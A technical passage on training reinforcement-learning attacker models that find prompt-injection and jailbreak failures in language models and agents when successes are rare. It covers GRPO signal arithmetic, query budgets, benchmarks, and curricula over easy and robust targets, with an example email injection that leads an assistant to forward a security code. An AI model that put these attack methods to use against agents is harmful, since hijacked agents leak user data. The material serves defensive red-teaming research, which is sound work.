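# Training Attackers to Find AI Failures with Few Queries and Rare Successes

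## Learned attackers and why their feedback is scarce

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures before someone hostile does. At first, people red-teamed large language models by hand, typing prompts and noting what went wrong. A learned attacker is a second language model that automates this work. Engineers train it to write inputs that cause failures in the model under attack, called the target. They usually use reinforcement learning, in which the attacker learns by trial and error from rewards.

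Training runs in a loop. The attacker receives a scenario, which consists of a task that the target will carry out for a user, a place where the attacker may write, and a failure to bring about. For example, the target might be an assistant with access to a mailbox, and the user wants a summary of the day's messages. The attacker may write the body of one email, and the failure is that the assistant forwards a security code to a stranger. The attacker writes a text, and software puts it in the mailbox and runs the target once, which uses one query. A checker then scores what the assistant did, and this score is the reward. The training algorithm adjusts the attacker's weights to make texts like the highly rewarded ones more probable.

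Limiting where the attacker may write keeps it from being rewarded for failures that no real adversary could cause. In *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), an attacker built at OpenAI may change only a single tool response, or a few unprivileged files, in each scenario. An attack that breaks the rules earns zero reward, whatever the target does in reply.

### Injections and jailbreaks

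A prompt injection is an instruction without authority that a model follows anyway, against the wishes of its developer or user. Wallace and colleagues distinguish direct injection, in which a chat user tries to override the developer's instructions, from indirect injection, in which the instruction is in a web page, email or file that an agent reads while it works. An agent is a model that can call tools, such as a search engine or a payment system. A jailbreak is an attempt to get help that the developer trained the model to refuse, for example by rewording the request or presenting it as role-play.

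Prompt injection and jailbreaking give an attacker different feedback to learn from. An injection succeeds only if the target makes one particular tool call with the right parameters, such as a transfer to the attacker's account. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Learning to Inject* that many jailbreak methods optimize a continuous quantity, the probability that the target begins its reply with words of agreement. That probability is a weak guide for injection, because a more agreeable model is not necessarily closer to making the right call. Jailbroken replies also vary in how harmful they are. In GPT-Red's jailbreak training, OpenAI scored each reply by how close it came to a maximally harmful answer, so an attack that drew out a vague hint could score higher than one that was flatly refused.

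This tendency has exceptions. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) trained jailbreak attackers on a plain safe-or-unsafe verdict. Some injections also have stages, which a trainer could in principle reward one at a time. In a set of data-theft tests from *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), an attack counted only if the agent fetched the user's data and then sent it off. An agent built on GPT-4 took the first step in 32.7% of cases, and the second in 97.7% of those. Partial credit would have helped very little there, because nearly all the difficulty lay in the first step.

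### Benchmarks and success rates

Three collections of injection scenarios recur in this research. InjecAgent pairs 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases, each starting when the agent reads the poisoned content. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has agents carry out 97 tasks in simulated office, messaging, travel and banking software, with 629 attack cases in its first version. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 open-ended tasks and 560 attack cases. Its tasks average about seven steps, compared with three and a half in AgentDojo, and the agent must follow some legitimate instructions from third parties to finish them.

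Debenedetti and colleagues check each attack with code that inspects the state of the simulated software after the run. They chose this over a language model judge because an injection that can hijack the agent might also hijack the judge. The code is more reliable, but it returns only whether the attack succeeded.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that cause the failure, and ASR@k is the share of scenarios that at least one of k attacks breaks. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) sampled ten attacks for every AgentDyn scenario and reported both ASR@1, the success rate of single attacks, and ASR@10. One of its attackers reached an ASR@1 of 18.3% and an ASR@10 of 45.0% against GPT-5.6-Terra, a recent OpenAI model. If every scenario had been equally easy to break, ten independent attempts at 18.3% each would have broken about 87% of them. The successes were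 therefore concentrated in some scenarios, which the attacker broke repeatedly, while all ten attacks failed on more than half.

Published rates also differ in what they count. Zhan and colleagues exclude malformed agent outputs from their main figure. Wallace and colleagues plot ASR against the number of queries, but in one of their two conditions the attempts are not independent samples, because the attacker reads each result before writing the next attack.

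### Learning from a group of attempts

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-maker without showing it any correct answers. The learner acts, receives a reward, and shifts towards the actions that paid. Its strategy, the rule by which it picks actions, is called a policy. For an attacker that is a language model, the policy is the set of probabilities it gives to each possible next word fragment, or token, and a complete attack is a string of such choices. Yin and colleagues write the goal of training as

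$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid z)}\big[r(z,p)\big]$$

where z is a scenario, p an attack that the policy π with weights φ writes for it, and r is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. The expression is just the attacker's ASR@1 on its training scenarios.

A raw reward is a poor guide to what the attacker should change, because a success teaches more in a scenario where almost everything fails than in one where almost anything works. Algorithms therefore use the advantage, which measures how much better an attempt did than expected. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a separate network to predict the expected reward. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) judged such a network too unstable and too computationally demanding for prompt injection. They instead used group relative policy optimization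 (GRPO), which first appeared in work on mathematical reasoning and estimates the expected reward from the rewards of the attempts themselves.

GRPO samples K attacks for the same scenario. These form a group. It runs the target on each, collects the rewards r₁ to r_K, and compares every reward with the rest of the group. In the notation of Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, the advantage of attack i is

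$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon},\qquad \bar r=\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K} r_j,\qquad \sigma_r=\sqrt{\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}(r_j-\bar r)^2}$$

Here r̄ is the group's mean reward, σ_r is its standard deviation, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The update raises the probability of attacks with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative advantage. It also clips the change in each attack's probability to limit how much one batch can change the attacker. In its standard form, it adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

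If four attacks in a group of eight succeed, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If only one succeeds, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the lone success has an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. The rare success counts for so much because the method divides by the standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among the method's biases, because it gives extra weight to problems that nearly every attempt gets right or nearly every attempt gets wrong. Ziakas and colleagues used a variant that only subtracts the mean, which would give the same lone success an advantage of 0.875.

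If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0, so the mean and every advantage are also 0, with or without the division. The target has run eight times, but the attacker has learned nothing about which of its texts came closer to succeeding. The advantages are also all 0 when all eight attempts succeed, but this rarely happens against a strong target. When rewards are yes or no, the attacker can learn only from an informative group, meaning one with at least one success and at least one failure.

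Wen and colleagues trained an attacker with plain GRPO. It reached an ASR of about 60% against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model without a special defence, but stayed near zero against commercial-scale models and models with defences against injection, even after long training. They attribute the difference to sparse reward, meaning feedback that is zero for nearly every try.

### What the attacker may see

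Feedback is scarcer when a query returns little besides the verdict. With the target's weights (white-box access), an attacker can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output. With token probabilities (often called gray-box access), it can detect that a refusal has become slightly less likely even though the target still refuses. A full transcript lacks these numbers but shows where an attack went wrong. For example, the agent may never have opened the poisoned file, or may have opened it and remarked that the contents looked suspicious. An attacker learns least when it sees only success or failure, which provides at most one bit per query.

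The term "black-box" obscures much of this variation. Yin and colleagues use it for an attacker that can query the target but has no access to its weights or output scores. Wallace and colleagues also use it for GPT-Red, which sometimes receives the target's whole transcript after a query, often with the token probabilities. Two "black-box" attackers may therefore have achieved their success rates with very different amounts of information.

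The timing of feedback also matters. The attacker in *Climbing the Hill* writes its text from the scenario description alone, and outcomes affect it only through updates to its weights. GPT-Red can query the target during an episode, read the result and revise its draft before submitting a final version.

Developers who test their own models can give an attacker any of this, but an outsider usually cannot get it. Chen and colleagues note that an attacker can learn whether an injection worked if it can detect the injected action, for example when a stolen file arrives in its inbox. Whether the agent also finished the user's original task is harder to find out, and they treat that knowledge as a stronger assumption.

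### Early history

Research on image classifiers had shown that attacks need far more queries when the target returns less information, before anyone attacked chatbots this way. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) built adversarial examples, which are pictures with changes so small that a person would hardly notice them but which make the classifier name the wrong object. They ran a new search for each picture rather than training an attacker. The search made random small changes to the picture and used the resulting changes in the classifier's output to estimate which direction to move. The median attack took 11,550 queries when the classifier returned its probabilities for all classes, and 49,624 when it returned only the top label and that label's probability. With the label alone, the median was 2.7 million, more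 than 200 times the first figure. In that last setting, they had to construct a score by adding random noise to a picture and measuring how well the wanted label held up. At the price they quote for one commercial service, about $2.40 per thousand queries, such an attack would cost about $6,500 per picture.

Perez, Huang and colleagues introduced reinforcement learning to this work in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), which *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) calls the seminal work on the approach. At DeepMind, they used one copy of Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, to write questions for a chatbot built on another copy, while a smaller classifier estimated how likely each reply was to be offensive. Feedback was plentiful because 3.7% of the untrained attacker's 500,000 questions drew an offensive reply, and because the reward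 was graded according to the classifier's probability. They fine-tuned the attacker on questions that had worked and then applied reinforcement learning, which raised the rate above 40%. The gain was narrow, though, since 78% of the resulting questions contained the same word.

The failure that attackers look for is now often an action by an agent, and the check for it gives a yes-or-no result. Developers also use learned attackers on released products. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one, trained by reinforcement learning, that looks for exploits in the company's browser agent so that engineers can patch them. Learned attackers have become much stronger. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that, in a replica of a public red-teaming contest, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human contestants.

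Targets have also become harder to break, partly because developers train them on what such attackers find, or train attacker and target against each other in self-play. GPT-5.6 Sol, released after GPT-Red, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. GPT-Red's output went into Sol's training, so an attacker with new ideas might do better, though it might also do worse. Yin and colleagues trained attackers directly against GPT-5.6-Terra and its sibling GPT-5.6-Luna with PISmith, a method designed for rare successes. They also tried RL-Hammer, the method of Wen and colleagues, which adds an undefended model to the training. Both methods scored 0% on AgentDyn, even with ten attempts per scenario. But another of their attackers, which started from the same small model and practiced on weaker targets first, broke Terra in 45.0% of scenarios. So Terra had weaknesses, and the attackers that scored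 0% had never found one to learn from.

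## Counting the budget and checking for a signal

Researchers report query budgets in different units, so comparing them takes some arithmetic. In RL-Hammer, Wen and colleagues train one attacker on 310 goals. It writes 8 attacks per goal in each of 40 epochs, which makes 310 × 8 × 40 = 99,200 attacks. Each attack goes to two targets, a robust one and an easier one, for a total of 198,400 target queries. The easier target is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which researchers can run on their own hardware, so only half of the queries need a paid API.

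AutoInject starts a new attacker for each pair of a user task and an injected task, and lets it query the target up to 260 times. Chen and colleagues, who developed the method, used a version of AgentDojo with 949 such pairs, so the attackers can make at most 246,740 queries in total.

### What the totals leave out

Some queries run the target for much longer than others. Yin and colleagues point out in *PISmith* that InjecAgent tests a single decision, while AgentDojo has the agent work through a whole task, such as booking a trip. RL-Hammer's 198,400 runs were on InjecAgent, so AutoInject's ceiling probably involves more computation than the two totals suggest.

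Judging can add as many model calls as attacking. Wen and colleagues check for the right tool call by parsing text, which takes very little compute. AutoInject uses a second model, usually GPT-4o-mini, to compare new attacks with the best one so far. In Chen and colleagues' pseudocode, this comparison is made for every attack, which could add 246,740 calls. But when they describe running time, they mention only one call per group of eight, which would add about 31,000.

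*Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts its budget in attacks written. Its method retrains the attacker while it works on a single harmful request, and allows 120 attacks per request. Part of the reward comes from prompting the target again to grade its own reply. If the target grades every reply, it runs 240 times per request, while the frozen attacker used for comparison needs only 120 target runs. The extra runs are unlikely to explain the method's gains, because in the one setting tested with larger budgets, the frozen attacker needed about 17 times as many attacks to do as well.

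Wallace and colleagues reward GPT-Red only for the attack it finally submits and discard its earlier calls to the target, so a count of submitted attacks would miss those earlier queries. Evaluation uses queries too. Each measurement of an attacker with ten attempts on each of AgentDyn's 560 cases takes 5,600 queries.

Computing time depends on how much of the work can run in parallel. AutoInject takes about an hour and a half to use its 260 queries on one graphics card, and it spends most of that time waiting for the target's provider to reply. Searching all 949 pairs one after another would take up to 59 days, but the searches are independent and can run in parallel. RL-Hammer has to run its batches in sequence because each update changes the attacker that writes the next batch. At 8 goals per batch, it goes through about 1,550 batches, although the 64 attacks within a batch can run in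 parallel.

### Training once or searching every time

A trained attacker has a large initial cost and is then cheap to use, while a search costs about the same for every new scenario. Suppose that training takes T queries, that the trained attacker then gets k attempts at each scenario, and that a search from scratch uses c queries per scenario on average. Training is cheaper when the number of scenarios N satisfies

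$$N>\frac{T}{c-k}$$

Training an attacker with RL-Hammer takes 99,200 attacks, plus ten attempts per scenario, while searching with AutoInject takes up to 260 queries per scenario. If every search uses all 260, the two methods break even at about 400 scenarios, or about 800 if runs of the easier target count as much as runs of the robust one. For 20 scenarios, searching is the better choice because it takes at most 5,200 queries.

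AutoInject can stop early once an attack has worked and the agent has also finished the user's task. This lowers c, but not by much against a strong target. Against GPT-5-nano, AutoInject broke 11.49% of pairs, so it used all 260 queries on each of the other 840 or so. Those failures alone took about 218,000 queries, 89% of the ceiling. Against Gemini-2.5-Flash, where it broke 58% of pairs, the failures took only 42% of the ceiling.

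The formula also leaves out what an attacker can learn in one scenario and use in another. Suppose that every attack has a 0.1% chance of working. A search that makes 260 independent tries per scenario will then succeed in about 23% of scenarios. An attacker shared across scenarios would succeed about 99 times in 99,200 attacks, not counting any improvement from learning, and each success would change how it approaches every scenario.

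*PISmith* compares a trained attacker with three search methods that start afresh on every test case. Yin and colleagues trained one attacker on 100 examples and tested it on 13 benchmarks against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model that its developers trained to resist injection. A single attack succeeded 87% of the time on average. The search methods averaged between 11% and 21% and used more target queries in total.

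Chen and colleagues compared searching for attack strings with training an attacker, RL-Hammer, on a small query budget. The strings, each optimized on a single pair with at most 260 queries, did as well as RL-Hammer or better on most of the new targets tested. RL-Hammer got 3,900 queries in total, but these were spread across 114 training tasks, about 34 per task, and amount to 4% of the attacks in its original setup. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how RL-Hammer performs on the budget its designers chose.

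Training once is also worthwhile only while the attacker remains useful. The attacker that Wen and colleagues trained on GPT-4o succeeded in 98% of tests against that model but 1% against GPT-5. A team that has to retrain for each new target must count T again each time. OpenAI, by contrast, trained GPT-Red against varied defenders so that it could attack models it had not encountered in training.

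### How often a group teaches anything

A budget of 100,000 queries is worth little if hardly any groups are informative, and simple probability gives the share that are.

Take one scenario, and let s be the chance that a single attack on it succeeds. If the attacker writes K attacks independently, they all fail with probability (1−s)^K and all succeed with probability s^K. Every other outcome is informative. Averaging over the training scenarios z gives the formula that Yin and colleagues use in *Climbing the Hill*:

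$$\Lambda_K=\mathbb{E}_z\big[\,1-(1-s_z)^K-s_z^K\,\big]$$

The formula assumes that attempts in a group are independent. This holds when a fixed attacker writes all K attacks before seeing any result. It fails if the attacker sees each result before writing the next attack, or if an outage makes a whole batch fail together.

When s is small, the expression is close to K times s. The table gives its value for groups of eight when every scenario has the same s.

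| Chance that one attack succeeds | Share of groups that are informative | Queries per informative group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 14 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 104 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | about 1,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.008% | about 100,000 |

At a success rate of 0.1%, the attacker needs about 125 groups to get one it can learn from. At 0.001% it needs about 12,500 groups, so a run of RL-Hammer's size would probably contain one informative group or none.

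Larger groups do not solve this. Each one is more likely to contain a success, but the same budget allows fewer of them. B queries make B/K groups of size K, and each group has a probability of about Ks of being informative, so the expected number of informative groups is about Bs regardless of group size. Group size does affect how strongly a single success counts. Under the standard formula, a lone success has an advantage of √(K−1), which is 1.7 in a group of four and 3.9 in a group of sixteen.

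*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) defines a threshold success rate below which most groups provide no training signal. For groups of eight, the threshold is about 8.3%. An attacker can therefore have a success rate well above zero and still waste most of its queries. At the worst point of training in that paper, 85% of groups produced no update.

Some training methods discard uninformative groups, which makes the updates cleaner. But *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) observes that the learner has already used compute to generate those groups. Its method predicts the difficulty of each problem first and runs only those of intermediate difficulty. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) notes that all such selection can only move effort to problems where a learning signal exists, not create a signal where the chance of success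 is zero.

Wasted groups are associated with poor results. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two variants of GRPO at many points in training and found a correlation of −0.86 between relative performance and the share of problems on which every attempt failed. This does not show that wasted groups caused the poor results, since a weaker model would both fail more often and score lower.

A cold start is the extreme case, in which the untrained attacker never succeeds and so has no signal. Yin and colleagues distinguish this from sparse reward because the remedies differ. For instance, PISmith gives extra weight to rare successes, which does nothing if there are none. In practice, whether an attacker faces a cold start depends on the budget. An attacker with a success rate of 0.001% will almost certainly find nothing in 1,000 queries, but has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100,000.

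### Why the average success rate misleads

Attackers with the same average success rate can get very different amounts of signal. Suppose three attackers each succeed 0.5% of the time on average. The first succeeds half the time in 1% of scenarios and never in the others, so about 1% of its groups of eight are informative. The second succeeds 0.5% of the time in every scenario, so about 4% of its groups are informative. The third always succeeds in 0.5% of scenarios and never in the others, so none of its groups are informative.

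For any given average success rate, the number of informative groups is highest when all scenarios have the same rate. The formula is concave in s, so raising the success rate by a given amount adds fewer informative groups in a scenario where attacks often succeed than in one where they rarely do. Plugging the average into the formula therefore gives an upper limit on the number of informative groups.

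The gap can be large in real measurements. In one test that Yin and colleagues ran against GPT-5.6-Terra, 1.9% of single attacks succeeded (about 34 successes), and at least one of ten attacks succeeded in 6.1% of the 180 scenarios (11 scenarios). If the successes were spread evenly across scenarios, 14% of groups of eight would be informative. Since they came from only 11 scenarios, the best estimate is that at most about 6% of groups would be.

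Concentrated successes have the advantage of being easy to find again. In the example with 1% of scenarios at s = 0.5, a single pass over 100 scenarios takes 800 queries and will almost certainly reveal the one that works. After that, nearly every group of 8 queries on that scenario is informative. With the even spread, getting an informative group takes about 200 queries, whichever scenario the attacker tries. However, an attacker that keeps returning to the productive scenario may learn something that works only there.

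### What zero successes prove

A run of failures puts an upper limit on s but cannot show that it is zero. If the true chance is s, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1−s)^n. The 95% limit is the value of s at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-s)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad s=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to medical readers in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). The failures in their case were complications that had not yet occurred in a series of patients.

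In *Climbing the Hill*, an attacker trained only against GPT-5-nano made 1,800 attempts on GPT-5.6-Terra without a success, which puts the upper limit on its success rate at about 0.17%. If every scenario had a success rate that high, about 1.3% of groups of eight would be informative, or two or three groups in each pass over the 180 scenarios. Yin and colleagues therefore say only that the chance of success was too small to give a usable signal within their budget.

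The limit applies to the average over the scenarios tested. The success rate for any single scenario is much less certain, because each scenario got ten attempts, and ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%.

More importantly, the limit applies only to the attacker that made the attempts. The untrained Qwen3-4B model that Yin and colleagues started from failed in all 5,600 of its attempts on GPT-6-Luna, which puts its success rate below about 0.05%. An attacker trained from the same model against other targets succeeded in 21.4% of its attempts on the same cases. Using the 5,600 failures to measure GPT-6-Luna's robustness would therefore have underestimated how often attacks can succeed by a factor of at least 400. Changing the attacker's instruction or the target's version also requires a new measurement.

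### How hard blind search can be

Suppose that a searcher has N candidate texts, that M of them work, and that nothing about a text hints at whether it will. Each failure then rules out one candidate and reveals nothing about the others. However cleverly the searcher chooses the order, the expected number of tries is

$$\frac{N+1}{M+1}$$

When M is large, this is close to N/M, which is 1/s. A searcher that samples at random with replacement needs exactly 1/s tries on average, and about 3/s for a 95% chance of at least one success. So without structure to exploit, an attack that works one time in a million takes about a million queries to find.

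Tasks with many steps can make s extremely small. The standard example is a combination lock with H dials and A positions on each, which opens only when every dial is right and gives no other feedback. Only one of the A^H codes works, so the formula above gives an average of about A^H/2 tries, which is five billion for ten dials with ten positions each. If each dial clicked when it was right, a hundred tries would be more than enough.

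Du, Kakade, Wang and Yang proved a stronger result in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2020). The number of episodes a learner needs can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if it starts with features from which it could approximately predict the value of every action. Their hard case is a tree of decisions with a reward at only one leaf.

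AutoInject finds successful attacks within 260 queries, even though writing an attack resembles opening a lock of this kind. Its attack strings can be 30 tokens long, so even with only 1,000 plausible tokens at each position there would be 10^90 strings, and the reward arrives after the last token. The search succeeds because the problem has a great deal of structure. Many different strings work, similar strings tend to have similar effects, and a language model already puts most of its probability on text that a reader would find meaningful.

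The theorems are therefore about worst cases and do not predict how long a search will take against a particular target. They show that no training algorithm is guaranteed to find a first success with few queries in every problem. Finding one that quickly requires something beyond the algorithm, such as a better starting attacker, an easier target or feedback on partial progress.

### Measuring the signal before training

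Nobody can calculate s for a real target in advance, but measuring it takes few queries. The test in *Climbing the Hill* runs the attacker, with its weights frozen, against the intended target on the training scenarios. Yin and colleagues made ten attempts at each of 180 scenarios, or 1,800 queries, before each of two training runs against GPT-5.6-Terra. That is less than 2% of the number of attacks in RL-Hammer's training.

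The attacker trained only against GPT-5-nano had no successes in this test. The other, which had also trained against GPT-5.6-Luna, succeeded in 1.9% of attempts, with the successes confined to about 11 scenarios. Yin and colleagues then trained both against Terra with the same algorithm and data. On the full benchmark, the first attacker ended with an ASR@10 of 1.6% and the second reached 45.0%, so a 1.9% success rate was enough to learn from.

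After training, 1.2% of the attacker's single attacks worked on the scenarios where all 1,800 of its earlier attempts had failed. It may have found a few successes during training, which would be consistent with the 0.17% limit. PISmith also rewards varied output, so training can change an attacker even if it never succeeds. The test correctly predicted a poor result, but it could not rule out some progress.

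The test needs enough attempts for a score of zero to be informative. The untrained attacker that Wen and colleagues used scored 0% on 100 test cases against GPT-4o, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 3%. After training on GPT-4o together with the easier model, that attacker reached 98% against GPT-4o. The initial zero was therefore a weak reason for pessimism, and a test on GPT-4o alone would have missed the successes that the easier model supplied.

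The training budget suggests a sensible size for the test. At a success rate of s, B queries will produce about Bs informative groups if the attacker does not improve, and more if it does. Suppose a team plans to spend 100,000 queries and wants at least 100 informative groups from its starting attacker. The attacker then needs a success rate of at least 0.1%. By the rule of three, 3,000 attempts at that rate have a 95% chance of producing at least one success, so the test uses 3% of the budget.

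Separate results for each scenario are more useful than a single average. If one of ten attempts at a scenario succeeded, a group of eight has an estimated 80% chance of being informative, because a random eight of those ten attempts would include the success 80% of the time. With two to eight successes, the estimated chance is about 98% or more, and with none or ten it is zero. Averaging these chances over all scenarios estimates the share of groups that will be informative, without assuming that successes are evenly spread.

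If the test finds no successes, Yin and colleagues' procedure looks for another target on which the same attacker sometimes succeeds, and trains the attacker there first. If no available target qualifies, the procedure reports failure without doing any training.

They also ran their Terra-trained attacker against GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in that family. On the scenarios they would have used for training, 7.9% of single attacks succeeded, and 16.7% of scenarios had at least one success in ten attempts. This was a stronger signal than the successful run against Terra had at its start. They did not train against Sol because its queries cost considerably more than Terra's and they could not afford enough of them.

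## Finding the first successful attacks

A better training algorithm does little for an attacker that never succeeds. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, showed this on a puzzle unrelated to security. A small language model had to find the route from the centre of a star-shaped graph to the tip of one of its arms. When the star had ten arms of ten nodes each, the untrained model never found the route. They trained it with a variant of GRPO and with three methods meant for scarce rewards, which respectively give credit to individual steps, reward progress towards the answer, and encourage at least one correct answer among several. The model's success rate stayed at zero with all four. On a star with three arms of three nodes, where the untrained model was right about 20% of the time, it learned the task with all four.

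The step-by-step methods failed because they still need some correct answers. They score a partial answer by completing it several times and counting the correct completions. If none are correct, every partial answer scores zero, so the scores can't be used to tell which steps are better.

Adding easier puzzles to the training data did work, with no change to the algorithm. When half of the puzzles had five arms of five nodes, the model learned to solve the ten-arm puzzles too. But puzzles with only two arms taught it to check two arms and then answer, which doesn't work when there are ten. An even mixture of all the sizes also worked, so Prakash and Buvanesh did not need to know in advance which puzzles would help. They tested only one kind of puzzle, though, and the method needs a model that can solve at least some of the easier ones.

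Engineers can similarly help an attacker get its first successes by having it copy attacks that already worked, training it on an easy target alongside the hard one, moving it through a sequence of increasingly hard targets, or starting with an attacker already trained on a different target.

### Copying attacks that already worked

In imitation, or supervised training, the attacker is shown scenarios paired with successful attacks and trained to make the text of those attacks more probable. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used imitation in *CoER* before training an attacker and a defender against each other. Two stronger models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Seed2.0, attacked an agent built on Qwen3.5-9B, and could make several attempts per task, revising after each failure. A program checked the outcomes and kept 3,995 conversations in which the attack eventually succeeded, containing 11,655 attacker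 messages. The new attacker was trained on all of these messages, including the early ones that failed, so it also saw examples of how to revise an attack.

Zhang and colleagues then measured the attacker against the original agent, counting only runs in which the agent reached a place containing an attack. The untrained attacker succeeded in 38.8% of these runs. Imitation raised the rate to 49.6%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 65.7%. This attacker never faced a cold start, so the experiment shows that imitation can improve a working attacker, but not that it can help one that never succeeds to start succeeding.

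The method depends on demonstrators already able to break the target. Collecting 3,995 successes takes about 10,000 attempts if 40% of them succeed, but about four million if only 0.1% do. A much smaller collection might be enough to start reinforcement learning, but Zhang and colleagues did not test how small it could be. They also do not report what resources they used to generate the attacks. The supervised training ran on 16 graphics processors.

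An attacker trained on many demonstrations can still be weak. Wen and colleagues compared RL-Hammer, which uses no demonstrations, with Jailbreak-R1, an earlier attacker that learned from a large curated set before reinforcement learning. On a standard collection of harmful requests, RL-Hammer succeeded against GPT-4o 99% of the time, while Jailbreak-R1 succeeded 10% of the time with one attempt and 47% with ten. The two methods differ in many other ways, so the demonstrations may not have caused the gap.

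### Training on an easy and a robust target together

Plain GRPO's success rate had stayed near zero against defended models, so Wen and colleagues looked for successes on an easier one. They first trained an attacker on a small Llama model and then switched to GPT-4o, where it got almost no reward even with further training. They attributed this to overfitting. However, midway through training on the Llama model, some of the attacks had also worked on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a defended model. RL-Hammer therefore runs every attack on both an easy and a robust target from the start, so that training can reinforce attacks that work on both as soon as they appear.

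The reward depends on which targets the attack breaks:

$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{both targets}\\ \alpha & \text{only the robust target}\\ 1-\alpha & \text{only the easy target}\\ 0 & \text{neither}\end{cases}$$

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At α = ½ the reward is simply the fraction of targets broken.

With α = ½ and groups of eight attacks, every reward is 0 or ½ early in training, because no attack breaks the robust target yet. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the ½, so the attacker learns exactly as if it were training on the easy target alone. If one attack then breaks both targets, four break only the easy one and three break neither, their advantages are about +1.89, +0.38 and −1.13 respectively. The attack that breaks both therefore gets five times the advantage of one that breaks only the easy target. Later, all eight attacks may break the easy target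 while only one also breaks the robust target. That attack then has an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38, the same as if the attacker were training on the robust target alone.

The easy target therefore keeps the attacker learning until it finds a crossover, an attack that also breaks the robust target. The reward doesn't make crossovers more likely, so the method works only if some attacks learned on the easy target transfer to the robust one. Partial credit also matters, because training was much slower and produced weaker attacks when Wen and colleagues replaced the graded reward with an all-or-nothing one.

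On InjecAgent, joint training raised the attacker's success rate against GPT-4o from 0% to 98%, while training on the Llama model alone left it at 0%. Jointly trained attackers reached success rates of 77% to 98% against five other defended or commercial models, including Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-4-Sonnet.

The figure against GPT-5 was 72%, but that attacker had trained on GPT-5-mini as well as on GPT-5 and the Llama model. GPT-5-mini may have served as an intermediate target that helped the attacker learn to break GPT-5. An attacker trained on GPT-5-mini but not on GPT-5 broke GPT-5 in none of 100 tests, so any benefit probably came from training on the two together.

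InjecAgent is also an easy setting, because the agent has only two tools and the attacker wants it to use one of them. On AgentDojo, where the agent has many tools, RL-Hammer succeeded 51% of the time against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude-3.5-Sonnet. These rates are more impressive given that the agents carried out the attacker's instruction only 63% and 40% of the time, respectively, when Wen and colleagues gave it to them as an ordinary user request.

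RL-Hammer had a 0% success rate against GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, which shows the limits of this approach. Yin and colleagues again used the small Llama model as the easy target, but without an intermediate model like the one in the GPT-5 run. A joint run with Terra, Luna and a weaker model might have done better, but each attack would then have required three queries.

### Training on a sequence of targets

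A target curriculum trains one attacker on a series of increasingly robust targets, starting each stage from the previous stage's weights. Yin and colleagues kept everything else fixed, including the scenarios, the attacker's instructions and the training method, PISmith. They begin training on a target only if the attacker already succeeds against it sometimes. Formally, they require the expected share of informative groups to be above some threshold at the start of every stage, but in practice they test only whether the success rate is above zero.

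Their procedure for building the sequence has four steps:

1. Freeze the current attacker and try it on the training scenarios against the final target and the other available targets.
2. Choose the final target if the attacker has any success there. Otherwise choose the most robust target on which it has any.
3. Train on the chosen target, then return to the first step unless it was the final one.
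4. If the attacker has no success on any available target, stop and report failure.

Yin and colleagues compared several sequences, all starting from the same untrained model with four billion parameters. They trained on the 180 GitHub scenarios in AgentDyn and tested on all 560 scenarios, with ten attacks on each.

| Training targets, in order | Tested on | ASR@1 | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Luna | 0.0% | 0.0% |
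| Luna and the Llama model together (RL-Hammer) | Luna | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, then Luna | Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna | Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, then Terra | Luna | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| Terra | Terra | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Terra and the Llama model together (RL-Hammer) | Terra | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Terra | Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, then Terra | Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

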